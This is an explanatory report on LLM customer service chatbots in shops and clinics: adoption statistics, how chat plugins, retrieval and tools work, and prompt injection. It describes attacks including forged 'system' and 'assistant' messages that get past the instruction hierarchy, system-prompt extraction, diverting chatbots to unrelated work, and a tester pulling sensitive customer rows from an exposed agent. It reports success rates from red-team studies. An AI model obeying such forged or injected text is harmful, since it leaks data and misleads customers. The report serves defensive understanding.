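# Customer service chatbots in retail and healthcare and their exposure to prompt injection

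## What customer service chatbots do in shops and clinics, and why they are common

A customer service chatbot is a program that answers a business's customers in ordinary language, usually in a chat window on a website or app and increasingly by phone. In this report, "the business" can mean a clinic or hospital as well as a shop. Shops use chatbots to answer questions about products, track parcels and handle returns. Clinics and hospitals use them to give opening hours, book appointments and sort out bills. Until recently, most chatbots followed fixed scripts, but many newer ones run on a large language model (LLM), which produces text in response to the text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude run on the same kind of model.

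The change made chatbots much more useful, but it also exposed them to prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source makes the model depart from what the business intended. A fixed script does not allow this kind of abuse. Anyone can write to a chatbot on a public website, and the model receives both the visitor's words and the business's instructions as text. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study of the ready-made chatbots on more than 10,000 public websites, traces the problem to LLMs' inability to reliably tell the two apart. The possible damage depends on what information the chatbot has and what actions it can take, and both vary widely.

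### Three kinds of chatbot

The oldest kind of chatbot follows rules. The customer clicks through a menu, or types a word that the program matches against a list, and gets a reply that somebody at the business wrote in advance. The trade publication Inside Retail describes bots of this kind in Australian shops, which guide customers through menus for delivery times, order tracking and returns, as little more than a clickable list of frequently asked questions. Mitchell (2025) writes in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that rule-based bots ran on rigid decision trees that broke whenever a customer went off-script. The advantage of this rigidity is that, although a customer can end up on the wrong branch, no clever wording will make the bot give a reply that the business didn't write.

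Some chatbots use an LLM only to answer questions. Customers can write whatever they like, and the model composes a new reply each time, so it can handle a misspelt product name, a question in three parts, or a follow-up that depends on the previous question. Woolworths, Kmart and Bunnings, all large Australian chains, have begun to roll out chatbots built on models from suppliers such as OpenAI and Google, according to Inside Retail. Nobody at the business reads the replies before the customer does, and some are wrong. A reply can mislead a customer or reveal something the business meant to keep private, but it does not by itself move money or change a record.

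The third kind is an LLM that can act. The business connects it to tools, which are functions the model can call to look up information or carry out a task, such as checking an order or booking a slot. The industry calls these systems "agents" or "agentic". According to Walmart (2025), its agentic Customer Support Assistant works out whether a customer wants to locate an order, process a return or update delivery details, and then does it. Modern Retail (2026) reports that Amazon's shopping assistant can set up recurring tasks, such as restocking household goods, and can buy a product automatically once the price falls to a set level.

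Chatbots that answer questions and chatbots that take actions differ mostly in their settings. The same model can serve as either, and a business can turn the first kind into the second in an afternoon by switching on a connection to its order system. The term "AI chatbot" in a survey or press release may therefore mean either kind.

### One message, from the chat window to a person

Suppose that a customer of an online shoe shop types: "My boots came in the wrong size. Can I swap them?"

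The chat window is often a plugin, a ready-made component that the owner adds to a website. Kaya and colleagues analyzed 17 plugins and found two arrangements. In one, the plugin sends the customer's message to the shop's own server, which forwards it to the company that runs the model, and the shop pays that company directly. In the other, the message goes to the plugin's maker, which deals with the model company on the shop's behalf and charges the shop a regular fee.

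Before the model can answer, software has to assemble the context, which is all the text the model receives: the system prompt, the conversation so far, retrieved documents and tool results. The system prompt holds the business's standing instructions, which customers normally do not see. For a shoe shop, it might give the shop's name, a friendly tone, the subjects to stick to, and a rule that large refunds go to a member of staff. The software must supply the earlier exchanges each time because the model does not retain them between messages. Some plugins keep this history on a server, while others leave it in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with every new message. Each piece of text also carries a message role, a label that identifies its source: "system" for the business, "user" for the customer, "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies, and "tool" for the results of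 look-ups.

The model's training does not supply this shop's rules on exchanges, so the software searches a collection of the shop's documents for passages that match the question and adds the best matches to the context. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Here it would probably find the returns policy and perhaps the page for the boots. A shop can fill the collection by hand with a list of common questions. Most plugins can also crawl the shop's website and copy its visible text, and many repeat the crawl at intervals to pick up new prices and products. Some plugins skip the search and paste a whole document into the context.

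If the policy allows exchanges within thirty days, the model needs the order date, so it writes a short structured request that names the order look-up tool and gives the order number. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the function and puts the result into the context under the "tool" label, so the model never opens the database itself. The model then reads the whole context again and may answer or call a second tool that creates a return label. A clinic's booking assistant works the same way, with one call to find free slots and another to book one. Kaya and colleagues list shipment tracking, web search and appointment scheduling among the tools that plugins support. Many commercial plugins connect to services such as the calendar program Calendly through a simple dashboard, and some let developers add their own functions, including ones that run code on the website's server.

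The system should check that the customer is allowed to see the order. The business can write this check into the system prompt, as a request to the model, or build it into the software that runs the tool. Customers will not notice the difference in ordinary use.

In the last step, the software passes the conversation to a person, perhaps because the right size is out of stock and the customer is annoyed. Walmart (2025) describes a similar case by phone. A customer who has received the wrong shoe size is driving and cannot open the app, so they call customer care. By the time a support associate picks up, the assistant has verified the customer's account and pulled up their recent orders. The associate starts from this information, which saves several minutes and also means trusting the assistant.

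### What customers ask for

Shops and clinics get different requests, but a chatbot needs similar things to handle them. The table sorts the requests by what the chatbot needs.

| What the chatbot needs | In a shop | In a clinic or hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Product questions, return rules | Opening hours, services on offer |
| The customer's own records | Order tracking | Questions about a bill |
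| The power to change something | Returns, refunds, discounts, account recovery | Booking and rescheduling, prescription renewals |
| Judgement that a business may prefer to leave to staff | Complaints | Complaints, symptom questions |

A single conversation can span several rows of the table. A shopper may ask whether there is a sale on, which requires only public information, and two messages later ask the chatbot to apply a discount. Account recovery is difficult because the customer has lost the password that would prove who they are, so the chatbot has to help someone it cannot yet identify. Answering symptom questions is technically the easiest service in the right-hand column to offer because it needs no connection to the clinic's systems, but a wrong answer can hurt someone.

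In healthcare, chatbots mostly handle routine work. Druid, a company that sells AI assistants, analysed 15 months of anonymised data from its own healthcare systems and found that 57% of use fell under patient access, identity and frequently asked questions. Telephone calls made up 54% of the interactions and typed chat 46%. These figures come from one seller's clients, who may not resemble hospitals in general. Fierce Healthcare's *Patients prefer healthcare providers' AI agents to public chatbots* describes a survey of more than 3,200 patients in eight countries by Salesforce, a software company that also sells products in this market. Respondents were open to AI agents for scheduling and billing, and were three times as likely to trust an agent inside a clinical system as a public chatbot.

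Large retailers use chatbots for selling as well as service. Alongside its support assistant, Walmart has a shopping assistant called Sparky, which finds items, summarizes reviews and helps customers plan for occasions, as Digiday's *Walmart says AI users build 35% bigger baskets than others* describes. The two assistants are similar from a security point of view because both are LLMs that read text from outside the company and answer the public on the company's behalf.

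### How many businesses use them

Official statistics mostly count AI of every kind, so they give only an upper limit on chatbot use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of U.S. businesses were using AI in some business function in early May 2026, compared with around 14% of retailers. Another 3% or so of retailers expected to start within six months. British figures look higher, but retail lags there too. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023, and that 18% used LLMs. About 21% of retailers use AI, according to Retail Week's *Wholesale and retail businesses slower to adopt AI than other sectors*, which draws on ONS data.

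Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), based on responses from 9,251 businesses and organisations, found that 19.2% had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past year, and that 28.2% of those had used virtual agents or chatbots. Together, these figures put chatbot use at roughly 5% of all Canadian businesses, up from 3% a year before. The same calculation gives about 14% for businesses with 100 or more employees. Some of those chatbots will serve staff rather than customers. A separate survey for Canada's Privacy Commissioner, which Western Standard reported, covered customer service specifically. It found that 16% of businesses used AI and that 15% of those used it for customer service applications such as chatbots, or between 2% and 3% of all businesses.

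So a small minority of businesses have a customer service chatbot, but they include some of the biggest in the world, so the chatbots reach many customers. Amazon told investors in 2026 that more than 350 million shoppers had used its assistant over the previous twelve months (CX Dive, 2026). The assistant was called Rufus until May, when Alexa for Shopping replaced it. Walmart says roughly half of the people who use its app have tried its assistant, Sparky. AI use in general also looks more common among American firms when they are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses a nationally representative Census survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function in the winter of 2025–26, and that these firms employed 32% of the workforce.

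The best figure for healthcare comes from a survey of 120 American health systems (groups of hospitals and clinics under one management). Asser (2026), in *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems*, reports that 25% of them had AI chatbots in use, mainly for front-end administration and access to care. In 36% of the systems, AI drafts replies to patients' messages, and this use is growing faster than almost any other in the survey. A model may therefore be reading patients' messages even at a hospital where patients see no chatbot.

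Clinics that put chatbots on their websites serve many patients who already use AI chatbots for health information on their own. The digital-health firm Rock Health polled 8,000 American adults in December 2025 and found that 32% had used one for this purpose, twice the share of a year earlier, and that 64% of those users did so at least weekly, according to Pennic (2026), in *Rock Health Survey*.

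### Why businesses adopt them

The most obvious reason chatbots are common is cost. A call-centre worker can take only one call at a time, and the business pays for all of it, including the time a customer spends looking for an order number. A chatbot can hold many conversations at once for a usage fee. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 heads of customer service in April and May and found that spending on AI had risen by 38% while overall budgets had risen by 2%. In an earlier survey of 321 such leaders, Gartner (2026) found that 91% felt pressure from their executives to bring in AI.

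Chatbots can also answer customers outside business hours, when 29% of the interactions in Druid's data took place. They avoid the problem of staffing for uneven demand as well. A fifth of the week's volume arrived on Mondays, so a business that relies on human staff must either employ more people than it needs on Wednesday or keep customers waiting on Monday.

Long waits are a more serious problem for clinics than for shops, because patients who are kept waiting may give up on treatment. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI use rises in health systems, but many patients still struggle* (2026) reports that 72% of patients struggle to get access to care and that 51% have abandoned attempts because scheduling was too complex. Hospitals with these problems have an obvious reason to buy a booking agent, but it is less clear that doing so has helped so far, since the same report puts AI use among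 providers at 91%.

Retailers also have a motive to offer assistants because people who use them spend more. Walmart's chief executive put the difference at about 35% per order for Sparky, and Amazon's chief executive gave a figure of 40% for American users of Alexa for Shopping. These comparisons between users and non-users don't show that the assistant caused the extra spending, since someone planning a large order has more reason to ask for help than someone buying a single light bulb.

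Plugins brought chatbots to small businesses by removing the need for an engineer. They are cheap, come with default instructions, and let the owner choose a model and add the website's content through a settings page. Kaya and colleagues found them on the sites of shops, health services, local governments, universities and international airports. ONS data suggest that shops prefer the lowest-cost options, since British wholesale and retail firms are among those that most commonly get their AI as free-to-use software.

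Chatbots that are easy to install can still be hard to maintain. Kaya and colleagues manually checked 200 randomly chosen websites from their list and found a working chatbot on 125. On another 37, the chatbot was visible but did not work, in 13 cases because the owner had used up their OpenAI quota. Owners who have not noticed that their chatbot has stopped working are unlikely to have thought hard about what strangers might type into it.

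### Disappointing returns, and customers who want a person

The case for adoption is stronger in theory than in measured financial returns. IT-Online reports that in a Gartner survey of 1,303 senior leaders, customer service leaders put a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets into AI, more than any of the nine other business functions, but only 24% of them could show positive financial returns across their uses of it. Health systems report better results. In a survey Asser describes, more than half of those that measure performance said they had earned back at least twice what they spent. However, the high returns he lists come from clinical documentation, coding and billing disputes. He gives no figure for chatbots, and the sample excludes systems that do not measure performance.

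Sellers tend instead to quote the share of conversations that end without a staff member stepping in. Druid reports 87% for its healthcare clients. This figure is useful for understanding workload, but it may not distinguish a patient who hangs up in frustration from one who got an appointment.

Customers have mixed feelings about these chatbots. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business buyers in February and March 2026. Half said that dealing with a company was easier when it used generative AI, but 87% said it was essential to be able to reach a human. Only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience with one, according to Gartner (2026). The same survey found that people who need help are about three times as likely to turn to an outside AI tool as to the company's own chatbot. Use of the outside tools nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots has not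 measurably changed since 2022. The lack of growth in company chatbots seems inconsistent with the hundreds of millions of people who use Amazon's shopping assistant. The difference may partly be that the survey asked about solving service problems, whereas most people open a shopping assistant to shop.

Businesses have not dismissed their service staff wholesale. In a survey of 321 service leaders that Gartner (2026) published in April, 31% had made AI-related layoffs among front-line workers or planned to by early 2027, and 85% were giving human agents wider duties. Walmart says it is giving its software support agents a growing number of tasks to handle from start to finish, which frees employees for more complex needs. Across the American economy, Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms with AI used it to help people with their tasks and only 2% had cut jobs because of it. The 2%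 may understate job losses, since their regressions link the deployment of AI in business functions to falling employment. The study covers every industry, so it cannot show the effect on call centres specifically.

Many businesses still use older chatbots or none at all. Most Australian retailers still run rule-based bots, according to Inside Retail, and the menus do a tolerable job of telling people where their parcels are. In Canada, 26.4% of businesses in health care and social assistance told Statistics Canada that worries about cybersecurity or privacy limit their use of AI, about double the 13.4% of all businesses.

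## What prompt injection is, and what it is not

Prompt injection is an attack in which text from an untrusted source makes a model depart from what the business intended. It involves three parties. The model's maker, such as OpenAI or Google, trains the model and sets limits that apply wherever it runs. The business adds its own instructions in the system prompt. An outsider, whom neither has reason to trust, supplies some of the text the model reads. Kaya and colleagues, who define the attack by these three parties, note that the outsider's text can look innocent. For example, a request for a short computer program is fine on a general assistant such as ChatGPT, but on a shoe shop's chatbot, answering it spends the shop's money on work the shop never offered to do.

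A business's intentions for its chatbot go beyond its written instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how the company's models should behave, includes the example of a chatbot that sells cars from a catalogue. A visitor tells it to disregard its instructions and sell a car for $1. The instructions don't explicitly forbid this, but the model should still refuse, because a car dealership would not want to give its cars away.

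OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term more narrowly, for attacks by a third party who is "not the user nor the AI". That would exclude a customer who tricks a shop's chatbot by talking to it. The narrow definition suits a personal assistant, where the user is the person to protect, but the broader one fits customer service better because the user may be the attacker. The Model Spec warns that users' goals "may not align with the developer's goals", and it gives a customer service chatbot on a shopping site as an example of the products it refers to.

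### One stream of text

A model reads its context as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes a reply by predicting one token after another. The system prompt, the customer's message, the returns policy and the order record all go into the same sequence. The model usually distinguishes instructions from information, but it learned to do this from examples, and nothing in its architecture enforces the distinction.

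Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Many websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. If a shop's program builds each command by pasting in whatever a customer types in the search box, a customer can type something that ends the search term and adds a new command, which the database then runs. This is called SQL injection, and it can let an attacker read or change an entire database. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the programmer leaves a blank in the command and the database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, never as a command.

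In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns security staff not to expect a fix for LLMs like the one for SQL injection. Inside the model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so there is no separate place for data. A developer can put tags around a customer's review to mark it as data, and this helps, but the tags are more text for the model to interpret. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and Fortune (2025) quotes a similar statement from OpenAI.

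The comparison also breaks down because a database never needs to follow instructions typed into a search box, while a chatbot must do much of what customers tell it to be useful. The same words can also be an instruction in one conversation and information in the next. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a paper on how models rank their instructions, gives the example of an assistant that reads email. When the user wants a summary, an email is material to report. Under a different request, the same email can carry an instruction to share confidential details. Even perfectly separating data from instructions would therefore not settle whose instructions the chatbot should follow, and for what.

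David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls an LLM "inherently confusable". He advises businesses to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, or to reconsider using an LLM if they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

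Model makers try to settle whose instructions count by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives some message roles more authority than others. Usually, system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool results. OpenAI adds a rank by reserving "system" messages for itself and giving the business the "developer" role, but the business's instructions still outrank the customer's.

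Under the Model Spec, tool results and quoted text have no authority unless someone with higher authority grants it. In one example, the instructions for a fictional company's assistant, Acme's, forbid free shipping but tell the assistant to adapt its style to the customer's saved preferences. The preferences include ending each reply with a thank-you and granting any shipping discount the customer requests. In the correct reply, the assistant thanks the customer but refuses free shipping. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list August 2026 changes to the Model Spec, but none concerns this ranking of authority.

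Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) state the rule exactly in *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI. The rule starts with the set of all possible replies, B₀, and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. Each role's instructions permit a set of replies, Cᵢ. If any of the remaining replies are in Cᵢ, the rule keeps only those, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If none are, it ignores the new instructions and leaves the set unchanged. For example, a shoe shop's system prompt might rule out every reply that grants a refund above £100. If a customer asks for an answer in French, only the permitted replies in French remain. If a customer demands a £300 refund, none of the permitted replies grant it, so the model should ignore the demand.

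Getting a model to follow this rule is much harder when someone is trying to make the model break it. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, simple tasks with a rule from a higher-ranking role, such as keeping a PIN secret or never mentioning competitors. A second model, which had no safety guardrails, wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, then tested and revised them. A short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the rule, and the training rewarded it when it had. Some requests only looked forbidden, so the model could not score well by refusing everything.

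Across 16 tests, average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models, offering bounties for success and letting them revise their attacks as often as they liked. They broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%. Adding a second copy of the model to check each reply lowered that to 7.1%. A single attempt on the retrained model worked only about 0.4% of the time, but the testers made an average of 52 attempts per task. The same retrained model had scored 100% on one of OpenAI's internal sets of prewritten injection attacks, so a perfect score on a fixed test is weak evidence that a model can withstand an attacker who keeps trying.

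Results also vary widely between models. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between instructions, some of them in a simulated shop and a simulated health support desk. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, the models upheld the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with a user and resisted instructions in tool results in 69.6% of cases. They refused some harmful actions more reliably than they reported information accurately. An instruction to close other people's support tickets worked about 6% of the time, while one to misreport the information in front of the model worked in more than half of cases. Misreporting is the greater concern for a shop whose chatbot only answers questions.

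OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that training leaves gaps partly because it cannot cover every situation in real use, and partly because a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that later lead to wrong ones. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give the user's request too much weight, even though the system prompt outranks it.

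The hierarchy also depends on accurate labels. Kaya and colleagues found that 8 of their 17 plugins, which serve about 8,000 websites, accept the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking whether the visitor has altered it. A visitor can therefore forge a message with the "system" label, and a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will obey it. In experiments, injected text got chatbots to do unauthorised work, such as coding, in 25–100% of cases when a plugin broke the role boundaries, compared with 0–25% when the boundaries held. The most widely used plugin has since received critical fixes, but many others remain vulnerable.

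### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is the person talking to the chatbot. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves text where the model will read it later, and doesn't need to use the chat at all. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists web pages, documents, emails and support tickets as places to hide such text. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article on health systems, says that in a hospital it could arrive in a clinical note from another provider.

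Direct and indirect injection can harm different people. A customer who attacks a chatbot directly knows that the reply results from a trick, so the harm falls on the business or on other people whose records the chatbot can reach. With indirect injection, the customer may be the victim. In McCauley and colleagues' shop and health tests, the user makes an ordinary request, and the hostile instruction is in a product description or support ticket that the model has to open to fulfil the request.

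In principle, indirect injection should be easier to resist, because a product description has no authority, while a customer's message has some and the model must work out how much. The lower average score for tool results suggests that it isn't easier in practice, although the two sets of tests differ in other ways. Kaya and colleagues also found that most of the plugins don't use a low-authority role when they add outside content to the context, so the model has no label showing that a stranger may have written it.

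### Jailbreaks, errors, lies and missing checks

A jailbreak is an attempt to get past the limits set by the model's maker, and it needs only two parties, the maker and the user. Goh and colleagues give the example of someone who presents a request as fiction or education to get unsafe medical advice. One way to classify a case is to imagine sending the same request to the model without the business involved. Unsafe medical advice would still break the maker's rules, so getting it through a clinic's chatbot is a jailbreak. Getting a pharmacy's chatbot to recommend a rival pharmacy breaks only the pharmacy's rules, so that is injection. One message can be both, and many of the tricks are the same. The business has more control over injection because it decides what its chatbot can access, while only the maker can retrain the model.

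A chatbot can also fail without any attacker. For example, if a customer asks whether sale items are returnable and retrieval finds last year's policy, the chatbot may wrongly say yes. Air Canada's chatbot made a similar mistake about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. The Model Spec separates mistakes in carrying out a task, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, from being misled by a third party. Better documents and more testing reduce such mistakes, but a filter for hostile messages would not.

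Persuasion is harder to separate from injection. If a customer falsely says that a refund never arrived and the chatbot pays it again, that is ordinary fraud, and a human clerk might fall for the same story. A second payment might be right if the story were true, so the fault lies in paying without checking the payment record. If the customer instead claims that a manager has lifted the refund limit for today, the message is injection because it tries to change the chatbot's rules, but it is also a lie that a clerk could believe. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving something away, rather than crude commands. Filters usually miss these attacks because spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie. A business can cap the refunds its chatbot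 can pay without first deciding whether such messages are persuasion or injection.

The last problem that can be mistaken for prompt injection is a missing access check. For example, a visitor types in a neighbour's order number, and the chatbot gives out the neighbour's address. This is not prompt injection, because the visitor did not trick the model into breaking its instructions. The order tool returns a record to anyone who has the number. One test is to replace the chatbot with an ordinary web form. If the address still leaks, the LLM was not the cause. The fix is for application code to check every tool call against what the logged-in user may do, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends.

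### The Black Lantern case

Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes an incident close to this boundary. The firm monitors its clients' attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider's input can reach a system and change what it does. A routine scan found a client's new website. It was a copy of an AI chatbot for programmers to work on, and it was open to the internet. When the firm's tester visited, the site logged him in as an administrator without asking for a password and showed him a dashboard of past chats.

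The tester spent an hour trying to inject instructions, and every attempt failed. But the chatbot readily explained that it turned each request into a database query and passed the query to another AI agent, which ran it. It also showed him the queries and listed the tables that the agents could read. When he began altering the queries, the chatbot refused anything that would run commands on the server or expose its settings, but it accepted requests that involved only the data. He then asked for all of a table whose name suggested that it concerned customers. The chatbot replied that the table was too large to display and offered him the first 100 rows. He accepted and received real, highly sensitive customer data. He reported the finding, and the site was offline before the end of the working day.

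This was arguably prompt injection. The client obviously did not intend to show its customers' data to strangers, and an outsider's text caused this to happen. As in the $1 car case, an intention can count even if nobody wrote it down. The tester had also been tampering with the queries, which an ordinary customer would not do.

Black Lantern Security decided that the incident was not prompt injection and classified it as excessive agency leading to the disclosure of sensitive information. Both are entries in a widely used list of LLM risks from OWASP, a software security foundation. Excessive agency means giving a model more data or power than its task requires. The firm's view is more convincing, because the chatbot was doing its job of fetching data on request. The failure was that the system treated a stranger as an administrator, since an employee with the right permissions could have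 sent the same messages and properly received the same rows.

The label matters because it determines what the client would fix. A company that believes it has suffered an injection attack will probably buy a filter, strengthen the system prompt or switch to a more resistant model. But this model had already resisted an hour of attacks, and even one with a flawless instruction hierarchy might still have offered the hundred rows. A login page, invented data in the development copy, and a database account that could not read customer tables would have helped. The last applies least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the data and powers its task needs. These measures would also have limited the damage if one of the injection attempts had worked.

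The evidence is limited because the firm sells the kind of monitoring that found the problem and doesn't name the client, and because an hour of failed attempts by one person doesn't prove that the chatbot was secure against injection.

### From an ordinary message to harm

The argument that ordinary contact with a chatbot can cause harm has four premises:

1. Anyone can put text before the chatbot.
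2. The model cannot reliably tell that text from instructions.
3. The chatbot holds data, powers or trust worth misusing.
4. No independent check stands between its output and the effect.

If all four premises hold, a question, a refund request or a complaint can carry an attack that does real damage. The argument doesn't establish how often this happens. It also covers only one route to harm, since Black Lantern's tester got the data without premise 2. He needed only an open entry point, a valuable database and no safeguard between them. But a business can block prompt injection itself by making any one of the premises false.

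Premise 1 is false for many healthcare chatbots. A hospital can put its assistant behind the patient login, and Goh and colleagues propose identity checks and limits on the number of requests as the first layer of defence. OpenAI's testers needed many attempts, so such a limit is useful. But a login only identifies the user; it doesn't make their messages safe, and in most shops anybody can open an account. A login also does nothing about text that arrives by another route, such as a review or a referral letter.

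Recent progress challenges premise 2 the most. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios of a test for AI agents that use a web browser. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external test of indirect injection. Even the older Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction that McCauley and colleagues put in a tool result, in all five runs. These results suggest that the weakness is disappearing, at least in the best models.

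For customer service, that conclusion is probably premature. Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% when the conflicting instruction came from the user, which is how a customer would normally attack a chatbot, and its perfect score came from a fixed set of attacks. Many businesses will also choose a cheaper model. Amazon's small model Nova 2 Lite resisted only 32.6% of the instructions in tool results. Whether Premise 2 holds therefore depends on the model, and a business would have to test its own.

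The objection to premise 3 is that a chatbot that knows only the opening hours has nothing to steal, so the worst an attack can cause is an embarrassing screenshot and a larger bill from the model company. This is true of many small businesses' chatbots, and it is a good reason not to treat every one as an emergency. But customers act on what a chatbot tells them because the business's name is on it, and a false answer about a symptom can do harm even if the chatbot has no access to a database. For chatbots with tools, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool. If the business could live with the result, premise 3 is weak.

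Premise 4 is the one that good engineering can most clearly make false. OpenAI compares a chatbot to a human agent who can grant refunds. The agent's employer expects customers to mislead its agents sometimes, so its software limits how much any customer can receive. Goh and colleagues want a gate that blocks any action outside the model's permitted scope, and they want a clinician to approve any record change or referral before the system makes it. Controls like these work even when an attacker has completely misled the model.

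Independent gates are also easy to confuse with rules in the system prompt, which are not independent because the model that enforces them is the one the attacker is trying to mislead. Kaya and colleagues found that strongly worded system prompts could stop visitors from diverting a chatbot to other tasks, but gave limited protection against attacks aimed at its tools. Independent gates do not protect a customer from believing a false answer unless something checks the answer before it appears on the screen.

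## Questions typed into the chat window

A visitor can get a chatbot to do things the business never intended just by asking questions. The chatbot may reveal its system prompt, do unrelated work at the business's expense, or write something embarrassing that the visitor then posts online. If the website displays replies carelessly, the chatbot may also write code that runs in somebody's browser. All of this can happen to a chatbot that has no tools, so even a shop that uses one only to explain its returns policy has some exposure.

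### Counting the websites

The best measurements come from Kaya and colleagues, who focused on small businesses and so left out more expensive and complex services such as Zendesk and Intercom. They searched the plugin directory of WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, and got 116 results. They excluded most of these because the plugins had almost no users, did not run on an LLM, or wrote articles instead of answering visitors. They kept seven and added ten commercial plugins that work on any website.

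Each plugin leaves a recognisable piece of code in the pages that use it. The researchers looked for this code in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The August 2024 archive covered 38.3 million registered domains, and 10,417 of them had one of the plugins. By April 2025 the number had risen 68% to 17,474. Two of the plugins, with about 1,200 sites between them, have no count for 2024, and without them the rise is about 56%.

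These figures count sites that contain plugin code, so they include sites whose chatbots no longer work. Most of the sites are small, and only about 7.5% of those on the 2024 list ranked among the million most popular websites.

### Conversation histories that a visitor can rewrite

Eight of the 17 plugins accept whatever conversation history the visitor's browser sends back. The plugin's maker then doesn't have to store the history, but visitors can rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies or add messages that nobody sent.

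All eight accept forged "assistant" messages, and seven also accept forged "system" messages. Either kind is enough to get around the instruction hierarchy. A model learns in training to refuse users who try to override the system prompt, but a forged label presents the same words as a system message. Kaya and colleagues point out that this changes only a single token in the context. Better training in the hierarchy would not help, because the real system prompt is still there and the model has two sets of instructions that both appear to come from the business.

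A forged "assistant" message exploits the model's lack of memory. The model treats the message as its own earlier reply and may continue as if it had already agreed to its contents.

An owner who reads the plugin's logs will probably not notice either attack. The affected plugins' dashboards leave out system messages, real or forged, and show the chatbot's original greeting even when the attacker has replaced it.

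A plugin's maker can easily add the missing check. The server can keep its own copy of the conversation and ignore the visitor's, or it can sign each message by attaching a code computed from the text and a secret key. If somebody changes the text, the code no longer matches.

Kaya and colleagues told all eight makers about the flaw in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own servers. Another maker said some features rely on changing messages and a fix would be "a delicate balance". Its plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts the message. The others had not replied or had not acted when the researchers published.

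### How often chatbots revealed their instructions

Before the fix, the researchers tested 300 randomly chosen websites that used the most popular plugin. When they simply asked for the system prompt, 1% of the chatbots revealed it. With a forged system message, 56% did, and with a forged assistant message, 55% did. Altogether, 219 of the chatbots (73%) revealed instructions.

The researchers had no copies of the real system prompts to compare with the replies, so they counted a leak whenever a reply contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot. Of the leaked prompts, 76% closely matched published templates, mostly the plugin maker's own. That many matches would be unlikely if the chatbots were inventing the instructions, which a model could in principle do.

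The jump from 1% to about 55% overstates the effect of the forged label, because the forged messages also gave the model a false reason to disclose its instructions, which the plain request did not. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simulated chatbot for a shop that sells water bottles and put the same hostile text into messages with different roles.

The researchers ran this chatbot on 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One attack was meant to extract the system prompt, and another to make the chatbot write a short computer program, a task unrelated to selling bottles. The researchers also varied the system prompt, using wording from live websites. The loose version told the chatbot to act as a sales agent but set no firm limits on other tasks. The strict version told it to refuse anything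 outside its role, and a third version added an explicit ban on coding. Each combination ran ten times, and the table gives the average success rates.

| Attack | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary customer message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Loose | 54% | 41% | 28% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Strict | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Strict, with coding ban | 60% | 42% | 1% |
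| Write a program | Loose | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| Write a program | Strict | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Write a program | Strict, with coding ban | 24% | 15% | 0% |

The figures for forged system messages cover only OpenAI's five models. Anthropic's and Google's models accept only one system message, at the start of the conversation, so an attempt to add another usually produces an error. This prevents one of the two forgeries on those models.

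Under either strict system prompt, ordinary customer messages succeeded once in 440 attempts. A shop with a sound plugin and a few firm instructions was therefore fairly safe from these attacks, even with models that are now old. With the loose prompt, the result depended on the model. Most of the leaks came from Google's three models, and two of those models did all of the coding.

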